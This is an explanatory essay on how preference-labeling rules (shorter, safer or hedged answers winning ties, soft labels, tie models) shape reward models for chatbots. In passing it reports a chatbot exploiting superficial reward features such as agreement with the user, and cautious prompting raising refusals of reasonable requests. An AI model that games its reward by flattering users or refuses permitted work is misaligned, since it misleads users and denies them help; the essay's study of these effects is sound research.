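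A developer can check for overcorrection by comparing a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses the difference as its measure of length bias. A judge that scores 80 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second has a bias of 20 points toward length. A correction can remove this bias and still make the judge less accurate. If it brings both figures to 65 percent, accuracy on an even mix of pairs falls from 70 percent to 65 percent.

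Removing one bias can also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several superficial features, so a chatbot that can no longer raise its score through length will exploit another feature, such as agreement with the user. The same could happen if labels that favor shorter answers teach the reward model to stop rewarding length.

A brevity tie-break has one advantage over the statistical correction, because it relies on someone who has read both answers. A careful rater can tell that 70 extra words about homeowners add substance and 70 words of greetings don't, while the formula counts them the same. This advantage is greatest for tasks such as arithmetic or fixing code, where raters can check that two answers accomplish the same thing. On contested topics, it depends on the rater noticing a missing viewpoint, and recording a tie at least lets the developer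 review the pair later.

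## The case for choosing the hedged or balanced answer

Choosing the hedged answer by default protects caveats and second viewpoints that a brevity rule can cut. But "hedged" has several meanings, and a rule that rewards hedging in one sense may also reward it in the others.

### Three kinds of hedging

Suppose a user asks about capital punishment. An answer can state calibrated uncertainty, for instance that researchers still dispute whether executions deter murder. (Uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, claims made with 70 percent confidence turn out to be right about 70 percent of the time.) An answer can also describe several views, such as that some murderers deserve to die and that courts will sometimes execute an innocent person. Or it can decline to take a side on whether the state should execute anyone.

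An answer can state uncertainty, list several views, or decline to take a side without doing the other two. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain states uncertainty but lists no views, and a chatbot that declines to take a side may be evasive, giving no information at all.

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its chatbots should behave. Its defaults, as listed in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, include separate entries for "Express uncertainty", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A rater who knows only that the more hedged answer wins in cases of doubt can't make these distinctions.

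### Why a developer might not want to take sides

One argument for the default is that a developer gains unusual influence over a moral dispute, such as abortion, if millions of people ask its chatbot about it and all get the same verdict. OpenAI wrote in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that setting all the limits on its chatbots' behavior by itself would break its commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". Its February 2025 Model Spec took a similar position, stating that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it" (quoted in Urdiales Antelo, 2025, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Now Has Fewer Limits and More Freedom*). OpenAI admitted that this could be controversial, because the chatbot may stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong.

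The default could also keep raters' own politics out of the labels. The roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT could hardly represent everyone who would use its successors. If a rater finds two answers about abortion rights equally well argued, the rater's own opinion may well decide the label. A rule to choose the more balanced answer gives the rater another way to choose, though it doesn't help when both answers are one-sided.

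Neutrality is also good for business. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and a chatbot that takes no side on abortion probably angers fewer customers. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to prefer neutral answers even if the argument about power were wrong, though this doesn't refute that argument.

The argument applies only to disputes about values. It gives a developer no reason to be neutral about whether the Earth is warming, because answering that question doesn't settle a moral dispute for anyone.

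### What a hedge is worth to a reader

For factual questions, the case for the default is that hedges help readers decide what to check. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. They showed 25 participants the opening words of a chatbot's replies, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on each reply or look up the answer later. Participants chose to look up the answer after about 90 percent of the uncertain openings. They relied on the reply about 90 percent of the time when it opened confidently or was a plain statement, so leaving out a hedge had much the same effect as expressing confidence.

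In later rounds of the game, participants gained a point for relying on a correct reply, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking up the answer. Looking it up was therefore better when a reply had less than a 50 percent chance of being correct. As with the safety default, the threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake, and it would rise to 75 percent if the penalty were three points. A hedge helps the reader on replies below the threshold and wastes the reader's time on replies above it.

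Zhou and colleagues had three new groups of 25 participants play 50 rounds each. The group that saw well-calibrated replies made the right choice 97 percent of the time. A second group, which saw five wrong answers stated confidently in the first 20 rounds, scored 76 percent in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86 percent later, when the chatbot was calibrated. A third group, which saw five correct answers with needless hedges, scored 66 percent in the miscalibrated rounds but 98 percent afterwards. Needless hedging therefore reduced accuracy more at first, but false confidence had the more lasting effect. The groups were small and the questions were trivia, but the results give some support for erring toward hedges.

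### How raters respond to uncertainty

Without a default that favors the hedged answer, raters may penalize hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined four public preference datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't favor those either.

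The gap is small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so about 47 percent of the texts with hedges were chosen. If the answers differed only in hedging, that would correspond to a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 0.12 points.

It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from a dislike of hedging. In a separate test of nine chatbots from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 53 percent of answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32 percent of those that expressed uncertainty. Raters who rejected hedged answers because they were wrong would produce the same gap. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so some of the labels may not reflect human choices.

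A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more strongly than the labels did. When Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, plain statements scored an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain statements implies that the plain one would win 99.7 percent of the time. Short replies about capitals are unlike most of the training data, so this gap isn't directly comparable to the gap in the labels, but a weak tendency there can evidently accompany a very large penalty in the scores.

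In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The study covered 1,500 answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

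Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters like assertive answers or that good answers sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say the direction is hard to determine. The error checks are more informative. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

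This is an argument for the default, but also a problem for it. A rater who believes the assertive answer has fewer errors isn't in doubt, so an instruction for cases of doubt won't change their label.

The experiment also shows how easily encouraging one kind of hedging can produce another. When Hosking and colleagues asked for cautious, uncertain answers, the share that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. They excluded those refusals from the main analysis. A developer who rewards uncertainty in training might not notice refusals rising as well.

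Both studies used chatbots from 2023 or earlier, but later work found a similar bias in reward models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how chatbots express uncertainty, cites a 2025 study that found a bias toward high-certainty answers in both a reward model and a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. These results concern models, so they are only indirect evidence about raters.

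Written criteria can favor confidence too. In its 2025 technical report on the chatbot Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI acknowledges that the rubric for its AI judge may favor answers that sound confident. Such a rubric works as a default against hedging. If two answers are equally accurate and one adds a caveat, the judge has a reason to choose the other, even though nobody wrote a tie-breaking rule against caveats.

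### Whose uncertainty the label records

A rater can be in doubt about a question that has a settled answer. A rater who has never heard of Palau can't tell whether its capital is Ngerulmud or Koror, but a chatbot may reliably answer correctly. If raters choose the hedged answer whenever they are in doubt, the reward model learns to favor hedges on subjects that raters know little about, whereas a calibrated chatbot would hedge on subjects where its own answers are unreliable.

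Raters and chatbots will sometimes be unsure about the same questions, because obscure questions are hard for both. Their doubts differ most in specialist fields, where a chatbot may know more than the rater. If raters choose the hedged answer whenever they are in doubt, a pharmacist asking about a routine dose would get a needless caveat because the raters weren't pharmacists.

A rater who can look up the answer can do better than choosing the hedged response by default. The direct response should win if it is correct, and the hedged one should win if both make the same mistake. *One Bias After Another* gives the ideal order for a reward model as correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, then wrong and direct. A rater in doubt can't use this order because it requires knowing whether an answer is correct.

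### OpenAI's rules for reviewers

In February 2023, OpenAI published part of its instructions to the reviewers who rated possible answers for ChatGPT. Kopytoff (2023) reports in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the document was dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated it that December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. The document's section on "culture war" topics named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights.

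OpenAI gave "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its broader guidance, and told reviewers not to favor any political group. An article on TechYes reproduces two narrower instructions. When a user asks about a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements, and where possible it should break a politically loaded question into simpler factual ones. For example, "Is immigration ruining the country?" might become separate questions about wages, crime and public spending.

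These rules concern what an answer should contain, and reviewers were meant to apply them more widely than a default for ties or doubt. If two answers about abortion are equally clear and accurate, the one that describes both sides wins because it follows the guidelines. But the rules can also decide comparisons that aren't close. A reviewer who finds a one-sided answer much more persuasive still has to mark it down.

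The guidelines didn't always require balance. According to Kopytoff, ChatGPT was allowed to write an argument for using more fossil fuels if a user asked for one. It was not supposed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements. A rater who always chose the more balanced answer would get the fossil fuel request wrong, since the user wanted one side.

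### Objectivity in the Model Spec

In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) argued that fixed rules aren't the right tool for deciding how a chatbot should approach controversial topics, and instead used defaults that developers and users can override. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the company as saying it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, so the Spec's passages on objectivity were meant to influence labels.

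According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI made objectivity a "user-level" default in February 2025. In the October 2025 version of the spec, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, while hints in the conversation can override a weaker "guideline". For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer criteria. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the chatbot should not infer that request from a guess about what they want to hear.

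*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reproduces one of the spec's new examples, in which a user who has previously said, "I'm a committed Democrat," asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far judges defer to government agencies. The approved answer explains the decision and then gives the views of supporters and critics. The rejected answer says that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. A rater could easily choose between these answers. thezvi complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The choice would be harder if the evidence clearly favored one party's claim.

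OpenAI doesn't ask for balance on every question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that the February 2025 Spec is "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". The Spec forbids praise for extremist agendas that promote violence, though it allows critical or factual discussion of them. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer begins "Absolutely!" A rater who preferred the more balanced answer might have chosen one that gave equal space to reasons not to celebrate.

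In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its chatbots should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The question "Why do vaccines cause autism?" has such a premise, and an answer that described two sides would leave it uncorrected.

### False balance

False balance means presenting a settled question as if it were open. Large studies have repeatedly found that vaccines do not cause autism, so the three kinds of hedging work very differently on that question than on capital punishment.

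| Kind of hedging | Should the state execute murderers? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | Helpful on disputed facts, such as deterrence | Misleading if it suggests real doubt about the evidence |
| Describing several views | Helpful, because people disagree about justice | Misleading if it gives the claim equal standing |
| Declining to take a side | Defensible, because the answer depends on values | Withholds an answer that researchers have |

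An answer about whether vaccines cause autism can mention that some parents believe they do, provided it also explains that the studies contradict them. But if labelers must choose the more balanced answer, they could pick one that only lists "both sides" over one that simply says no.

Someone has to decide which questions are open before raters can use the rule. OpenAI made some of these decisions in its 2022 guidelines when it treated fossil fuels and genocide differently. If the guidelines don't cover a topic, the rater has to decide, and a rater who doesn't know the vaccine research may think a question about vaccines is open. That rater is also the most likely to be unsure about the answers and to need the default.

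Suppose 100 raters compare a clear answer about vaccines with a falsely balanced one. Seventy know the research and choose the clear answer, while 30 are unsure. If the unsure raters split evenly, the clear answer wins 85 to 15, a score gap of log(85/15), or about 1.7 points. If they all follow a default to the balanced answer, the clear answer wins 70 to 30 and the gap falls to about 0.8, which roughly halves the reward for getting the answer right.

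Supporters of the default can reply that a developer might make the opposite mistake and treat a live dispute as settled, which will train its chatbot to give one side's answer to everyone. Scientific opinion also changes, so a list of settled questions can become outdated. The list is still needed, but these are good reasons to keep it short and review it.

### A narrower default

A developer can reduce the risk of false balance by having someone sort the questions before raters compare answers, much as OpenAI did with safe and unsafe requests in its work on rule-based rewards. For questions about values, raters in doubt would choose the answer that describes the main views fairly. For factual questions, they would look up the evidence and choose the answer whose confidence matches it. Many questions would need both treatments, since a user who asks about capital punishment may want to know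 about deterrence as well as justice. Sorting would take more work than adding a sentence to the guidelines, and the people doing it could be biased too. But it would at least make disagreements about whether a question is open visible, while a default rule makes them hard to see in the labels.

For factual questions, developers could also correct the reward model directly and give raters no hedging rule. *One Bias After Another* does this by comparing the model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The average difference gives a direction that represents hedging, which the researchers remove before the model calculates its score. After the correction, all five reward models tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when they had ranked them wrongly. This is closer to calibration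 than a rule based on the rater's doubt, because the preference for hedges depends on the model's own mistakes. However, the researchers used questions with known answers, and moral disputes have no answer key to check the result against.

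## The case for giving raters no default

When a default favors the safer, shorter or more hedged answer, a rater who sees no winner records one anyway, and the developer can't tell that label from a real preference. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs and see a tie in 30 of them. If they record the ties, the developer can later give all 30 to the shorter answer, or to the safer one, and compare the resulting reward models. The developer can't do this once raters have applied a default, because nothing marks which 30 labels were ties.

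People who want no default disagree about what a rater should do instead. Some want the rater to choose by personal judgment, and others want the rater to record the tie or the doubt.

### Trusting the rater's judgment

OpenAI relied partly on raters' personal judgment in its instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. It told them to decide borderline cases by asking themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help them with the task.

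The argument for giving raters no default is that people can often recognize a better answer without being able to explain why. A rater comparing two condolence messages may find both polite and appropriate and still know which they would rather send. A default rule to prefer the shorter message could override that judgment.

But OpenAI's question came last in a list of priorities. On most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. A more helpful output could win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. When two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower. If they couldn't tell which was more likely to do harm, they had to mark a tie. Raters therefore followed a safety rule first, marked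 ties when in doubt about harm, and used their own taste only in the remaining cases.

OpenAI also set different priorities for the training labels, putting helpfulness first. It was considering giving truthfulness and harmlessness more weight in training too, but warned that a model trained to refuse might refuse innocuous requests. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, so the question about the customer assistant may have had little effect on the training labels.

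OpenAI also screened applicants, partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and about which outputs were better, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent. Among the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the US or Southeast Asia. Raters who passed the screening would probably choose much as the researchers did, so it partly served the purpose of a written rule.

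*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), which draws on OpenAI's guide, leaves more to the rater. It defines the more helpful answer as the one "you personally find more useful" and sets no order of priorities. Raters use a scale from 1 (answer A is much better) to 8 (answer B is much better). Raters who consider the answers tied must pick 4 or 5, which also stand for a slight preference for A or B, and the guide has no rule for choosing between those two numbers.

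A developer reading the data can't distinguish a rater who slightly preferred A from one who saw a tie and clicked 4. Treating every 4 and 5 as a tie would discard real slight preferences along with the false ones.

Wang and colleagues deliberately left out a tie option to keep raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. Their data gives this some support. Raters first scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then chose between the two. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, the averaged choices still favored one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A form with a tie option might have lost many of those preferences.

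However, some of them may come from NVIDIA's rule to pick the shorter answer in a tie. Some raters also wanted to declare a tie, which the form didn't allow. In about 7.6 percent of the written justifications, raters never said which answer was better, and in a few of those they said the answers were equal.

### Skipping unfamiliar topics

A tie option doesn't suit a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge, because the answers may differ greatly in quality. Lambert tells such raters to do some light research or skip the task. His example is a rater who doesn't know who Harry Potter and Hermione are and is given a request for a conversation between them. NVIDIA told raters to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct, and some raters skipped tasks they couldn't rate effectively.

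Skipping can make labels much more accurate. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a drug interaction, one of which is wrong. Fifteen know the subject and choose the right answer, five wrongly think they know and choose the other, and 80 have no idea. If everyone must choose and the 80 guess, the right answer wins by about 55 to 45, a score gap of 0.2 points. If the 80 skip, it wins 15 to 5 and the gap is 1.1. A default to the safer or more hedged answer would give all 80 votes to whichever answer fits the rule, even if it is wrong.

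Skipping reduces coverage. In the example, the developer has 100 people read the pair and gets 20 labels. Specialist subjects would lose the most labels. Skipping also depends on raters recognizing when they don't know the answer. The five in the example who are confident and wrong make up a quarter of the remaining votes, up from a twentieth. And if raters are paid only for tasks they complete, they have a reason to guess.

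Little published evidence shows how often raters skip. In NVIDIA's data, fewer than 10 percent of tasks had under three usable labels, a figure that includes cases where raters rejected both answers. This suggests that skipping was uncommon, though one or two of a task's five raters could skip it and still leave enough labels.

### Recording the tie

Instructions differ in what they count as a tie. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how far human and AI evaluators agree across languages and cultures, raters could choose either answer or "Both are equal". They were told to choose "equal" only if necessary, when they couldn't analyze the answers or when both were garbage. If both answers were good, they had to pick the better one. An "equal" label in this data therefore mostly means doubt or two failures, rather than two equally good answers. The raters also had to explain each choice in a voice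 recording of 20 to 35 seconds, which could help a researcher recover the reason.

*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes human comparisons between another model and Aya, a language model from Cohere's research lab that covers 101 languages. Raters could mark a tie as "Both good" or "Both bad", but they were instructed to use ties "sparingly". These comparisons seem to have been used to evaluate finished models, so they are weak evidence about how Cohere labels training data.

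An instruction to use ties sparingly is itself a weak default. It leads raters to turn some ties into wins but doesn't specify which kind of answer should win, so raters decide more pairs by habit. The instruction is understandable because a tired rater can finish a batch quickly by marking every pair a tie. A developer could guard against that more directly by including some pairs with an obvious winner and checking which raters mark them as ties.

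An older design keeps ties and doubt apart. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents using people's comparisons of pairs of short video clips. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers split the label evenly between clips that people called equal and left out the pairs they couldn't compare. That seems right, because only "equally good" is a judgment about the clips. OpenAI also split the label evenly for ties in WebGPT (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web.

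### Soft labels and clamping

A half label is one example of a soft label, a training target that can lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If q is the target probability that answer A beats answer B, the loss becomes

loss = −q × log sigmoid(rA − rB) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(rB − rA).

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the score gap rA − rB equals log(q / (1 − q)). For example, a target of q = 0.8 gives a gap of about 1.4.

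Cohere used soft labels to train the reward model for Command A, its 2025 language model. Training had two stages, and the second used about 350,000 high-quality examples. The target probability was 99.9 percent for "gold-standard" winners and 50 percent for "gold-standard" ties, which correspond to reward gaps of 6.9 points and zero. But Cohere excluded ties from the preference pairs it built for instruction-following, which it also used to train the reward model.

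An AI judge can produce a soft label even if its prompt has no tie option. In its constitutional AI experiments, Anthropic gave the judge a conversation, two answers marked A and B, and a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Anthropic rescaled the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" to add up to 100 percent and used them as the training target. A judge that barely favored A might give it 55 percent, which would move the preference model's scores for the two answers only 0.2 points apart. Anthropic reported that this worked much better than rounding each judgment to a clear winner, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

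This didn't work when the judge reasoned step by step, because it usually named the better answer in its reasoning and became almost certain of its choice. Anthropic then clamped the labels to between 40 and 60 percent, replacing any value outside that range with the nearest limit. Wider limits of 20 and 80 percent improved the results only slightly.

Clamping reduces justified certainty as well as false certainty. With limits of 40 and 60 percent, a judgment of 99 percent becomes 60, whether the worse answer contained instructions for a bomb or was merely a bit rude. The target gap for that pair falls from 4.6 points to 0.4, which is only about twice the 0.2 gap for a 55 percent judgment, which clamping leaves unchanged.

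Anthropic described the improvement but gave no figures for it. The benefit may have come from representing the judge's doubt more accurately or just from making the reward model less extreme, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### What decides when there is no rule

The main objection to having no default is that when raters have no preference but must choose, their choice may depend on mood, habit or the order of the answers.

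Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied people who answer questions without having a real opinion. Converse found in 1964 that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets used in research on chatbot training. Both contain scores for single items and no pairwise choices. The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found that 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

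The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs, compared with 20 percent across the dataset. Annotators with many consistent pairs probably pulled the overall figure down, so it's hard to give a single rate for how unstable the scores are.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which someone had scored exactly the same prompt and answer more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted the cases into four categories:

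| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: a mistake in doing the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
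| Genuine preference that hasn't settled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The 57 percent is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so it doesn't estimate how many labels in the dataset are non-attitudes. The categories also depend partly on the subject. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because there is little in a greeting to have a preference about, but the same instability on a political question would probably count as a constructed preference.

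Scores may also be less stable than choices. Someone could give a greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next, yet prefer it to another greeting on both days. But choices weren't very stable either in the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people made the same choice 68 percent of the time. If each choice was either completely stable or a coin toss, only 36 percent were stable.

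This objection applies more strongly to forced choices than to recording ties. A rater who has no preference between two greetings can mark a tie if the form allows it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the pattern of answers dramatically, so people seem to use such options. A tie option helps less with the question about Kanye, because the annotator may have sincerely found the neutral answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

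The order of the answers can also act as an unwritten default. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second answer won 41.6 percent of tasks and the first won 36.5 percent. Most of the difference came from close calls:

| Strength of preference | First answer won | Second answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 14.8% of tasks | 18.5% of tasks |
| Stronger | 21.7% of tasks | 23.1% of tasks |

One would expect this if order matters most when raters have little else to go on. But the second answers may have been better, since they also received the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3 percent of tasks, against 33.9 percent for the first answers). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer raters read last made a stronger impression.

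AI judges can be much more sensitive to order. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, report a position bias of 25 to 75 percent in GPT-4 and Claude. Those models are too old for the figures to describe judges in 2026, but the figures show how large the effect can be.

Favoring an answer for its position is one of the easier habits to neutralize. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 80 percent of tied pairs. If the developer shuffles the order, each kind of answer comes first half the time and wins half the time, so the reward model learns nothing from the habit. Without shuffling, a chatbot whose answers always come second wins only 20 percent of the ties, and the reward model learns to penalize its style by up to 1.4 points. A developer can also show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times,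 the order decided the choice, and the developer can record a half label.

### When raters' habits cancel out

Shuffling doesn't help with habits that concern the answers themselves, such as a liking for bullet points. Supporters of having no default can reply that these habits differ between raters. If one rater likes bullet points and another finds them impersonal, their choices partly cancel out over many labels, whereas a written rule pushes every rater the same way.

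Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out when this reply works. They are mainly concerned with raters who work under stress, but their mathematics applies equally well to habits. Let s stand for a rater's state, which changes the scores that the rater would give. The reward model then learns from the average across states:

P(A beats B) = average over s of sigmoid(rA(s) − rB(s)).

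Suppose two answers are equally good, but only answer A uses bullet points. Half the raters add one point to an answer's score for using bullets, and the other half subtract one. Answer A wins 73 percent of the time with raters who like bullets and 27 percent of the time with raters who dislike them. Its average win rate is 50 percent, so the best-fitting score gap is zero.

If 70 percent of the raters like bullet points, answer A wins 59 percent of the time and the gap is about 0.4 points. More labels won't remove that gap, because they only measure the same bias more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that any persistent shift in one direction can survive averaging, even if the raters work independently. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and ways to test it but has no data of its own.

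A written rule could still do more damage. If raters were instructed to prefer bullet points in a tie and complied 90 percent of the time, the gap would be 2.2 points, more than five times as large. But a developer can find and delete a written rule more easily than a shared habit, which may go unnoticed.

Even habits that cancel out make the reward model underestimate the difference when one answer really is better. Suppose answer A should lead by two points, and raters are again evenly split on bullet points. Those who like them choose A 95 percent of the time, and the others choose it 73 percent of the time. The average is 84 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.7 points.

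The reply fails when raters share a habit, and they do seem to share several. People tend to prefer longer answers, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Screening raters for agreement with researchers, as OpenAI did, could also produce a group with similar tastes.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that unstable ratings can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators rated content as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. If the inconsistency had been evenly scattered noise, removing it should not have moved the average much.

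Part of this pattern could be an artifact of the scale. Annotators who score nearly everything above 90 can hardly produce a 15-point difference, so they look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Developers could find raters who choose at random with little extra work by repeating a few pairs during labeling, but this wouldn't reveal a shared habit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time. To detect a shared habit, developers would have to compare different groups of raters or ask them how they interpret the criteria.

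AI judges are the hardest case for this reply because one model may label the whole dataset. Anthropic's judge produced about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons, with no second judge to balance its tendencies. Anthropic did choose one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, and found that this made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout. Varying the principles can average out the effects of wording, but not a tendency that the judge has under all 16. Using several models as judges could help more, provided they don't all have the same tendency. A developer who relies on a single judge and gives it no tie-break rule should at least use its probabilities as soft labels or let it record ties.

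## Whether a tie-break rule affects only ties

Defenders of a tie-break rule, such as picking the shorter or more hedged answer, call it harmless because it applies only when nothing else separates the answers. It does seem harmless if raters still choose the better answer whenever they see one.

A tie-break rule changes only the labels of raters who see a tie, but raters don't agree about which pairs are ties. Suppose ten raters compare two answers, one of which is slightly better. Five choose the better answer, three choose the worse one, and two see a tie. If the rule counts both ties as votes for the worse answer, the vote is five to five. The reward model is then trained to score the answers equally, even though the eight raters who saw a difference all voted for the answer they preferred.

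### A model with room for ties

Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry accounts for the two raters who saw a tie by assuming that people can't detect very small differences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Rao and Kupper's explanation that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to produce a real preference.

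In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater perceives the true score gap D between answer 1 and answer 2, plus some random error. The rater chooses answer 1 if the perceived gap is above a threshold, log theta, and answer 2 if it is below −log theta. Anything in between is a tie. With the same kind of random error as in Bradley-Terry, this gives

P(1 wins) = sigmoid(D − log theta)

P(2 wins) = sigmoid(−D − log theta)

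P(tie) = 1 − P(1 wins) − P(2 wins).

Theta is at least 1, and a larger theta means more ties. When theta is 1, there are no ties and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

The easiest way to interpret theta is through pairs of equal answers, where D is zero. If raters see a tie in a share t of those pairs, then

theta = (1 + t) / (1 − t).

A tie rate of 20 percent gives a theta of 1.5 and a threshold of log 1.5, or 0.41 points. Each answer wins 40 percent of the time.

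### Sending every tie to the same side

The following derivation doesn't come from a published paper, but it needs only Rao and Kupper's formulas. Suppose a default sends every tie to answer 1. Answer 1 then gets the label unless the rater actively prefers answer 2, so its win rate is

1 − sigmoid(−D − log theta) = sigmoid(D + log theta).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of D + log theta in place of D. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on enough labels therefore learns a fixed bonus of log theta for whatever kind of answer the default favors. The bonus doesn't depend on D, so it is as large on clear pairs as on equal ones.

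With the default in place, a rater chooses answer 1 whenever its perceived lead over answer 2 is above −log theta. A rater who never sees ties but adds log theta points to answer 1 would make the same choices, so no one can tell from the labels which rater produced them.

| Tie rate among equal pairs | Theta | Learned bonus | Favored answer's win rate on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 55% |
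| 20% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 35% | 2.08 | 0.73 | 67.5% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.10 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues used a theta of 3 in their experiments because they assumed that raters would see a tie in half of all equal pairs. They didn't estimate theta from raters' choices.

### What happens on clear pairs

When one answer is better by one point and theta is 1.5, about 64 percent of raters choose the better answer, 20 percent choose the worse one, and 16 percent see a tie. How the developer handles that 16 percent affects what the reward model learns.

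| Treatment of ties | Better answer's share of the labels | Learned gap (true gap: 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 72% | 0.96 |
| Dropped | 77% | 1.19 |
| Default for the better answer | 80% | 1.41 |
| Default against the better answer | 64% | 0.59 |

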